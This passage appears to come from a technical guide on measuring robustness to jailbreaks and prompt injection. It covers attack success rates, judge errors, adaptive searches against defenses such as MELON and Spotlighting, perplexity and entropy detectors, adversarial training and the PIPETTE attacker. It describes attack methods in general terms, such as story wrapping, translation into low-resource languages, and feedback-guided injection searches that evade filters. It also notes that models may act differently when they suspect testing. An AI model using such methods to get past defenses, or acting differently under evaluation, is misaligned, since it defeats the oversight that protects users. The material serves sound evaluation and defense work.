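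Repeating a plain request many times is a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama-2-7B each of 160 unaltered requests 50 times at a high temperature, and their judge flagged at least one reply for 83% of the requests. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% with about as many tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Anyone who proposes a new attack should still show that it beats repeating the plain request as many times.

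Changing how many replies each attack is allowed can reverse their ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B using 50 requests. An attack that repeatedly rewords the request was allowed up to 25 replies per request and succeeded on 64% of them. DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, was allowed one reply and succeeded on 32%. When both were allowed up to five replies, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewording attack on 16%. The new limit also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, which may have hurt it as much as the loss of replies did.

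The goals can also be flawed. Some of the 160 supposedly harmful requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that broke no rule. Answering a harmless request is helpful, but the original study counted such answers as successful attacks.

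### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues showed how much a success rate can depend on the attacker. Of the 12 defenses they attacked, three add instructions to the prompt, three retrain the model, four put a filter around it, and two rely on a secret that the attacker is assumed not to know. They used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and a contest with more than 500 human participants, and chose the methods they thought most likely to work on each defense. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, while most of the papers that introduced those defenses had reported rates near zero.

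The attacks were adaptive in both senses. The attacker trained by reinforcement learning received the methods section of the paper that described the defense. In each session it wrote five versions of its message and received the target's output and a score after each one. In the evolutionary search, a language model received earlier attempts with the agent's responses and a rating from 1 to 10. When the defense was a filter, the search also received the filter's confidence score.

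AgentDojo's static attack had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta-SecAlign, the open model trained to resist prompt injection. The search raised it to 96%. The success rate against Spotlighting, which uses special markers to help the model distinguish trusted from untrusted text, rose from about 1% to over 95%.

Results for MELON, a defense that runs the agent twice, help separate the effect of revising attacks after feedback from the effect of knowing the defense's design. In the second run, MELON replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarize what the tools returned. If the agent still takes the same actions, they probably came from an injection. On Llama-3.3-70B, a search that revised its injections after feedback but was given no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, because some of its injections happened to work only in the first run. A search given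 MELON's design targeted such injections and succeeded 95% of the time.

Even these rates do not belong to a defense alone. The table gives success rates under the static attack and then under the search, for the same defenses on three models:

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Meta-SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
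| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| PIGuard (a filter) | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

GPT-5 Mini withstood every static attack without any added defense, so a static test on it could not show whether a defense helped. Spotlighting made almost no difference to the search's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lowered it from 75% to 47% on GPT-5 Mini. PIGuard was the most effective defense on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with the filter, compared with 74% without it.

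### How strong should the attacker be?

Nasr and colleagues followed the usual practice in security research and assumed a knowledgeable attacker with ample computing power, so that a low attack success rate would reflect a strong defense rather than a weak test. They accept a system as secure even if its only protection is that breaking it would take an impossible amount of computation, but not if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors.

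Real attackers often have fewer attempts and less information than researchers do. Damianakis and Psounis give AutoPI hundreds of attempts and access to the user's task. They acknowledge that an outsider rarely knows how a company has set up its agent and risks detection with every failed attempt. They therefore say that their success rates don't estimate the risk in ordinary use.

This is a good reason not to read 96% as the chance that a criminal will succeed, but a weaker reason to trust the defenses, because many failed quickly. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of the successful searches needed no more than 14 queries. The slowest combination in the table, MELON on GPT-5 Mini, had a median of 110 queries. A shop that blocks customers after five suspicious messages would stop many such searches, unless the attacker could practice on a similar chatbot elsewhere. Reporting the success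 rate at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts lets readers look up the rate for the kind of attacker they are worried about.

### What the judge counts as success

The choice of judge made the largest difference in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues. One attack translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the replies back. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases gave it a success rate of 96.0% across three models. When a language model instead scored how useful the replies were, the rate was 2.7%. Of 50 replies from Vicuna that the researchers read, 31 neither refused nor helped with the request but just translated it into English.

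The stricter judge followed the scoring rules of StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed because existing judges overstated how well jailbreaks worked. The judge decides whether the reply is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), then rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

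A reply with ratings of 4 and 3 scores 0.625. A refusal scores zero, and the judge must treat a reply without any relevant, specific information as a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes.

No judge in the study was consistently stricter than the others. A trained classifier scored the translation attack at 62.7% and DeepInception at zero, while the StrongREJECT rules scored DeepInception at 37.3%. The judges used different definitions of failure, so a report that gives only an "attack success rate" omits the definition behind it.

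### How judge errors change the rate

Even with an agreed definition, a judge makes mistakes. If the target really fails on a share $\alpha$ of replies, and the judge catches a share $t$ of those failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless replies, the expected result is

$$\text{reported rate} = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues show how one judge can make two equally safe models look different. In their example, both models fail half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On one model, it catches 76% of the failures and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless replies, so the measured attack success rate is 46%. On the other, it catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless replies, so the measured rate is 60%. Such differences occur in practice. Earlier researchers noticed that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way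 of responding safely for harm, which rarely happened with other models.

A judge's errors can be large. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a combination of judges that misses 16.4% of hazardous replies and wrongly flags 37.9% of safe ones. By the formula, a model that actually fails 10% of the time would appear to fail 42% of the time, and one that fails 30% would appear to fail 52%. According to the paper, the benchmark's absolute rates should not be read as precise, and each system is graded against a fixed reference. This comparison works as long as the judges make similar mistakes on both.

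Repeated attempts add to the problem. The judge in the evolutionary search example, which wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, would produce these rates with different budgets if its errors were independent:

| Tries per goal | Reported success rate of a target that never fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful and the judge flags them all. It still flags about ten harmless replies for each harmful one, so only about one flag in eleven is correct.

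When Biroli audited the judge in his Best-of-N experiments, he found that almost all the successes it had reported on the 20 hardest requests were false. The judge had wrongly marked about 1.4% of the replies to those requests as successes. If errors at that rate are independent, 100 tries will produce at least one false success 76% of the time. False successes distort the results most on the hardest requests because those have few real successes.

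### Can judges be trusted?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with human labels on 6,642 replies from five attacks on four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for replies wrongly flagged as harmful, and the lowest after it. Another audit from 2026 seems to disagree with this one.

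*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports much better results for six judges on two other sets of human labels. A judge using the StrongREJECT rules agreed with the human labels on 89.5% of replies in one set and 93.0% in the other. The best judge, JADES, breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately. It agreed on 92.3% and 95.2% of replies, and wrongly marked 5.8% and 3.9% of the unsuccessful replies as successful.

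Much of the difference probably comes from which replies people labeled. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only replies that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged. This removed the plain refusals, which any judge can recognize, and left a larger share of replies that mislead judges. The audit is therefore much more useful for testing whether another judge can verify a reported success than for estimating how often judges err on all replies. The labeling standards also differed. People in the *Coin Flip* audit counted a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked, whereas the StrongREJECT rules give higher scores for useful detail.

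Mu's figures don't remove the concern about large attempt budgets either. If errors were independent and occurred at JADES's rate of 5.8%, 20 tries at a goal would produce at least one false success 70% of the time. The true figure could be much lower for a target that mostly gives plain refusals.

Adding judges helps less than one might hope. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) used three judges, plus a fourth model to settle disagreements. It tested for ordinary mistakes, such as writing too many sentences, and each test had a written standard of correct behavior before any judge saw a reply. Pairs of judges agreed 80% to 87% of the time. But the target was a weak model that failed nearly every test, so high agreement was likely by chance. Two judges that marked replies "fail" at random, one 97% of the time and the other 90%, would have agreed about 88% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures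 agreement beyond chance, was slightly below zero.

Agreement by task type was more informative. The three judges were unanimous on every reasoning task but disagreed on a third of the instruction-following tasks, so those verdicts most need a human check. AdversaBench has only 45 starting prompts, and no outsider checked its standards. *A Coin Flip for Safety* adds that panels can be nearly unanimous and still wrong, because judges share blind spots. It recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. A person can then read them, which takes little time when the search has discarded thousands of others.

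### Coverage

A success rate also leaves out how many different ways of breaking the target the test found. Let $R_c$ be the share of scenarios that a target survives against the best attack of class $c$. If $C$ contains all the classes of technique and the test tries only those in $S$, then

$$\min_{c\in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c\in C} R_c$$

Leaving a class of attack out of a test can raise the lowest survival rate measured, but never lower it. Suppose the refund chatbot survives 90% of scenarios with false claims of authority, 80% with hypothetical cases and 30% with messages in another language. A test that omits other languages would give a minimum of 80%, however long it ran.

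ASPIRE, the system that He and colleagues built, shows how success and coverage can diverge. It tests agents for indirect prompt injection and keeps a map of how outside text might reach each of the agent's actions. One component, Explore, looks for new weaknesses, while another, Exploit, repeats and extends attacks that look promising. He and colleagues count a vulnerability as a distinct combination of harmful consequence, injection method and place of injection that worked at least once:

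| Components used | Share of tests that succeeded | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A developer who looked only at success rates would choose Exploit over Explore and find less than a third as many vulnerabilities. Exploit found fewer partly because, on its own, it could work only with candidates from an initial inspection of the agent. The counts also depend on how finely the system divides consequences and methods, so they cannot be compared with another tool's counts.

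The ranking of defenses also changed when He and colleagues measured coverage. PIGuard lowered ASPIRE's success rate on AgentDojo the most, from 52.4% to 42.0%, but left 84 of the 96 vulnerabilities in place. MELON lowered the success rate only to 51.0% but left fewer vulnerabilities, 78.

He and colleagues also compare ASPIRE's 52.4% success rate with rates below 1% for two published rival methods. This comparison is much weaker because ASPIRE could choose its own harmful consequences and write the user's request, while the rival methods were limited to the benchmark's fixed tasks. The result is evidence that the agent has weaknesses outside the benchmark, but it does not show that ASPIRE writes better injections.

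*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how many kinds of risk an attacker covers, how varied its prompts are and how faithful they are, and found that these goals trade off against one another. An attacker that covers more kinds of risk may therefore produce less varied or less faithful prompts, and a single score would not show that tradeoff.

### People and automated attackers

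In 2025, people as a group were still stronger attackers than the evolutionary search. Nasr and colleagues compared the search with the participants in their contest on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. This compares many people with a single run of a program. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

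The contest also shows how much a success rate depends on what is counted. Contestants beat every challenge, so the success rate per challenge was 100%. But against MELON, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any of the six models. Many contestants were beginners or sent the same thing repeatedly, so the rate per submission reflects the contestants more than it reflects MELON.

By late 2026, people no longer had the advantage. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios on a copy of a 2025 contest, compared with 13% for people. Human testing has also become harder, according to Matt Fredrikson in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). His company, Gray Swan, runs public contests and tests models for the leading AI developers. He says that in 2024, skilled contestants could usually break even the best-protected chatbots within about a day, but models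 have become much more robust since then. Attacking an agent may also involve planting text on a website or in a forum, which takes more technical skill. According to Fredrikson, fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but the low success rates of recent attacks on new models are consistent with his account.

The best automated attacker now seems stronger than a typical contestant, but the evidence comes largely from one private system. Public tools are much weaker. In the AutoPI comparison, none broke more than 6 of 97 scenarios with Claude Haiku 5.5. Outside testers without access to a system like GPT-Red still have good reason to hire skilled people.

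### What a usable report states

Both Chouldechova and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues list what testers should record. Combined with the points about adaptation and coverage, their advice comes to the following for the refund chatbot:

| Item | What the shop's report might say |
|---|---|
| Target | The model version, the chatbot's instructions, the temperature and any filters |
| Attacker | An attacker model that saw only replies, knew the refund policy and revised its messages after each reply |
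| Budget | 20 conversations per goal, up to 8 messages each, stopping at the first confirmed failure |
| Goals | 40 false statements, with the full list and how the testers chose them |
| Definition of failure | A return period or refund destination that contradicts the written policy |
| Judge | The judge's version and instructions, and its error rates on a sample that people labeled |
| Result | Failures on 3 goals in the first conversation and 12 within 20 |
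| Baseline | Failures on 5 goals when the tester asked the plain question in 20 conversations |
| Coverage | 12 techniques tried, of which 4 worked; no tests in languages other than English |
| Missing data | 2 goals that the attacker model refused to pursue |

The baseline shows how much of the attack's success repetition alone would have achieved. The report should also state whether the same judge guided the search. Repeating the whole test would show how much the 12 varies by chance.

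Testers should also keep every message, reply and verdict, so that other researchers can apply a stricter judge or a lower limit on attempts without attacking the chatbot again. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the saved data from earlier studies were not detailed enough to recalculate the rates.

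## How these inputs differ from standard training data

The failures that a tester saves after a search look like an ordinary dataset, because each one is an input with a known right answer. A developer may want to use them as one, either to estimate how often the model fails or to train the next version. But ordinary data comes from a process that ignores the model, such as recording customers' messages or collecting photographs from the web. Inputs built by a search differ from it in five ways:

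| | Standard training data | Adversarial test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A sample of what people write or photograph | The search keeps an input because the model failed on it, so failures are common by construction. |
| Link to a model | Can train or test any model | The search follows one target's gradients, scores or replies, so another model may handle the result correctly. |
| Probability | Mostly typical text and images | Many searches reward only failure, so they often end at inputs that would hardly ever occur otherwise. |
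| Variety | Comes from many people and situations | Repeating a trick usually pays as well as finding a new one, so a thousand inputs may test one weakness. |
| Ageing | Dates slowly, as the world changes | Once the developer has fixed a weakness, the inputs that exploited it no longer show where the model fails. |

The failure rate on these inputs therefore doesn't measure how often a model fails in use. Suppose the shop's tester saves 200 messages that each drew a false refund promise. The chatbot failed on all 200, but the shop still doesn't know how often it tells customers something false. If one customer message in 50,000 resembles the saved ones, and the chatbot fails on half of those, such messages lead to one false promise in every 100,000 customer messages.

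Importance sampling can rarely correct for this, because few search methods give the probability of producing a particular message.

Recent models also often voice suspicion that somebody is testing them. Their replies to contrived messages may therefore differ from their ordinary behavior.

### Recognizing attacks by their statistics

A simple program can often distinguish attacked images from ordinary ones. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) used a Fourier transform to describe each image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, then trained a standard classifier to detect attacks from the strength of each pattern. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, it detected every AutoAttack image. On small ImageNet pictures it missed 11%, but fewer than 1% when it also used the network's internal activations.

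The same detector did about as well as guessing against two attacks on CIFAR-10 images. It missed 43% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's attack and 53% of those from DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point where the network's answer changes.

Much of the difference probably comes from the size of the changes. AutoAttack's gradient methods can use the whole budget, while the other two attacks search for the smallest change that works. The network had no adversarial training, so a much smaller change would have fooled it. AutoAttack was still easier to detect than other attacks when Lorenz and colleagues tried smaller budgets, so size doesn't fully explain the difference. None of the attacks was designed to avoid detection.

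For text, the usual measure is perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds the text less predictable:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. If every fourth token is instead a stray fragment with a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises to about 300.

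GCG's suffixes usually score far higher than that. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites an earlier measurement in which nearly 90% of them had a perplexity above 1,000. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports that perplexity almost perfectly distinguished strings produced by a GCG-based method from real users' messages to chatbots.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a filter that rejects prompts with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. They set the limit just high enough to admit every plain harmful request in AdvBench. In tests with five open models, the filter stopped nearly all GCG prompts. It also rejected about 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it checked the text in windows of ten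 tokens.

Jain and colleagues then changed GCG's loss so that it also favored probable text. Nearly all the resulting prompts could pass the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. A stronger preference for probable text made the attack ineffective.

### Attacks that look ordinary

GCG produces high-perplexity suffixes because of a weakness in its search, but a suffix can fool a model without high perplexity. *AutoDAN: Interpretable Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) describes a gradient-based method, distinct from the genetic algorithm also called AutoDAN. It generates a suffix from left to right, choosing each token for both its readability and its effect on the target model. The suffixes had a perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for real user prompts. A perplexity filter would have had to reject over 90% of ordinary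 prompts to push the attack's success rate below 60%.

Attacks written by language models are hard to filter because they can read like ordinary text. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) reports that a diffusion model's attack prompts had about the same perplexity as harmless prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google's tests, in which a perplexity filter worked extremely well on unreadable strings but poorly on readable attacks.

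Pratap and colleagues tried a perplexity filter on publicly circulating jailbreaks, and it flagged none in 3,000 test records. This is partly because they had defined the jailbreaks they wanted to study as fluent text with ordinary perplexity. The records are also far from independent, because the whole collection had only 100 prompts. The test is still evidence that such prompts are easy to find.

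Fluent attacks may be unusual in ways that perplexity doesn't capture. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) collected 1,012 attacks from GCG and four methods that produce more fluent text. They chose ordinary prompts with similar perplexity for comparison, so that perplexity could not separate the two groups. Their detector tracks entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, and raises an alarm when it stays above the level typical of the system prompt.

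On Llama-2-7B, the detector gave a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt 88% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. About 80% of its alarms were in the added suffix. The attacks were not designed to evade this detector.

Some inputs that fool models are not artificial. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A by gathering unaltered photographs and keeping only those that a standard network misclassified. Other networks also did very badly on them. For Adversarial NLI, Yixin Nie and colleagues asked people to write sentences that would make a model misjudge whether one statement follows from another. Other people checked the answers, and the researchers repeated the process against stronger models.

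Most of these photographs and sentences could plausibly appear in a training set. But accuracy on ImageNet-A doesn't estimate accuracy on photographs in general, because the researchers removed the ones that the filtering network classified correctly. So although adversarial inputs are often improbable, their essential feature is that they were selected because a model failed on them.

### Patterns that people do not use

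In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the noise added to an attacked picture of a dog contains real information about the classes, though it may seem meaningless because the picture still looks like a dog.

They define a feature as any number that one can calculate from an image, such as how pointed the ears are or how strong a faint texture is. Let $y$ be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature $f$ is useful if it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the most damaging change in the allowed set $\Delta$:

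$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Suppose ear shape has an average agreement of 0.8 with the correct label, and an attacker can lower this by at most 0.1, to 0.7. Ear shape then still points to the right animal. A faint texture has an average agreement of 0.3, but an attacker can lower it by 0.5, to −0.2, so it points to the wrong animal. A network trained in the ordinary way tends to use both features because both improve its accuracy. People don't use the texture, so the attacked image looks unchanged to them.

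To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only such non-robust features matched the labels:

1. Take a normal CIFAR-10 training image, such as a dog, and pick a class at random, such as "cat".
2. Change the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label it "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new network only on images made this way, and test it on normal images with their correct labels.

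The new network classified 63.3% of the normal test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original images and 10% expected from guessing. Its training labels had all seemed arbitrary to humans, so it must have learned mostly from the small changes.

In a stricter version, the new labels followed a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog as a frog. A network that learned to recognize the visible dog would then label normal dogs as frogs. The new network still classified 43.7% of the normal images correctly, even though the visible features were paired with the wrong label throughout training.

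This account also explains why attacks often transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a change that disturbs these features in one network tends to disturb them in another. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on five sets of medical images, and accuracy was well above chance on all of them. On one set of tissue images it was 59%, compared with 11% for guessing.

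Not every attack works this way. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked a network and tested the resulting images on four copies trained from different random starting points. With small budgets, a sizable share of the successful images hardly affected the copies. The researchers call these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights. With larger budgets, most of the images also affected the copies.

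Adversarial images built specifically not to transfer between models were also fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes, 86% of them went back to their original label, compared with only about 5% of ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) images.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They built images with only robust or only non-robust features and used them to train networks in four ways, three of them without labels. On CIFAR-10, robust features gave at least 79% of the accuracy that normal images gave in all four, while non-robust features gave as little as 31%. Li and colleagues therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts that help mainly when a network learns from labels.

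These objections narrow the claim but don't invalidate the main experiment, which Crawford and colleagues reproduced. Ordinary networks do use patterns that people ignore, and many attacks exploit them. These patterns can cause mistakes even without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which ordinary networks do worse than adversarially trained ones, and attributes this to non-robust features.

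### Training on the failures

A developer who finds failures will usually want to train the model on them. Adversarial training makes the search part of every training step:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's search, and the outer minimum is the training of the weights $\theta$. For each batch of photographs, the program attacks every image with PGD and adjusts the weights so the network classifies the attacked versions better. It attacks the updated network in the next batch, so the attacks change as the model does.

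With ten PGD steps, each update in adversarial training takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. The trained network usually loses accuracy on unaltered images because it has to give up features that are useful but fragile. In the medical tasks that Mouton and colleagues studied, the loss was 2 to 12 percentage points. But on four of the five datasets, adversarially trained networks did better than ordinary ones on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images. On degraded retinal scans, their accuracy was 61%, compared with 28% for ordinary networks.

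Running a full search for every training example is rarely practical with language models. Jain and colleagues estimate that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than an attack on an image. One alternative is to train the attacker and its targets together, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. Another is to collect successful attacks in advance and train on them.

Adversarial inputs stop being a fair test of a model once it has trained on them. A low failure rate may mean that the model has become robust, or only that it has learned to recognize those particular tricks. Holding back a random tenth of the collection doesn't solve this, because the held-back inputs probably use the same tricks as the rest. A developer gets a better test by keeping whole techniques out of training and running a new search for adversarial inputs against the retrained model.

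*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SecOPD, a model trained to resist prompt injection, carried out the attacker's task in only 0.5% of tests with fixed attacks from AgentDojo. An evolutionary search with up to 248 attempts per task succeeded on 30% of tasks, though part of the gap comes from the extra attempts.

### PIPETTE: when a stronger attacker gives a weaker defender

*PIPETTE*, from November 2026, also tests whether the attacker that succeeds most often supplies the best training data. The researchers trained two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. They saved every successful injection and trained a separate defender on each attacker's collection.

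Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and saved 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and saved 4,282. The researchers then tested the defenders on 40 new tasks from AgentDojo with three attacks not used in training: a fixed list, TAP and an evolutionary search. After reinforcement learning, the most successful attack against each defender hijacked 47.5% of the tasks for the one trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% for the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

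The table gives the results for both models and two kinds of defender training, along with those for PIPETTE's own attacker. Supervised training means imitating correct behavior:

| Model and measurement | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: training tasks broken | 33.39% | 68.75% | 70.54% |
| Hijacked at worst after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
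| Hijacked at worst after supervised training | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: training tasks broken | 25.18% | 27.32% | 41.07% |
| Hijacked at worst after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Hijacked at worst after supervised training | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith produced the weaker defender in three of the four set-ups. However, there were only 40 test tasks, so each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. The largest gap is 19 tasks against 11, while the gaps in the other three set-ups are one or two tasks and could easily be chance. The evidence that a more successful attacker produces a worse defender is therefore weak, but the results do show that doubling the attacker's success rate does not necessarily produce a better defender.

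He and colleagues suspect mode collapse. Thousands of rewordings of one trick may teach the defender to resist only that trick.

PIPETTE's attacker earns an extra reward for new strategies. A language model first describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The program reduces these descriptions to a list of recurring strategies, which it calls a dictionary. When a new injection works, another language model rates how fully the known strategies explain it. The rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the explainability score (ES), and the extra reward is

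$$r = \text{success} \times (1 - \text{ES})$$

Success here is either 1 or 0. A successful injection that claims the user's task is already complete might have an ES of 0.9 if the attacker has often made that claim before, so it receives an extra 0.1. A successful injection that uses a mostly unfamiliar method might have an ES of 0.2 and receive an extra 0.8. A failed injection receives nothing extra, however original it is.

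The program regularly rebuilds the dictionary and keeps the old strategies in it, so the attacker can't keep getting rewarded for one new strategy or for returning to an old one later.

Training on this attacker's injections gave the lowest hijacking rate in all four set-ups, with 3 to 11 fewer tasks hijacked than with the two rivals. The attacker also broke the most training tasks, so its variety did not make it less successful. The strategies it had found by the end of training also explained an unfamiliar set of injections much better, with an average ES for Qwen3-4B of about 0.60, compared with about 0.20 for RL-Hammer.

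A defender must also still be able to complete ordinary tasks. Supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Qwen3-4B completed from 61.9% to 49.5%. PIPETTE's own training method gives the defender feedback on each token instead of only on the final result. It compares how likely each token the agent writes would be if the agent were told to ignore the injection and if it were told to obey it, and rewards tokens that are more likely under the instruction to ignore it. Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks after training with this method on injections from PIPETTE's attacker.

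He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that lack of variety alone caused the differences between defenders, since the collections also differed in size and sampling. Nobody has checked the language model's ES ratings against human judgments.
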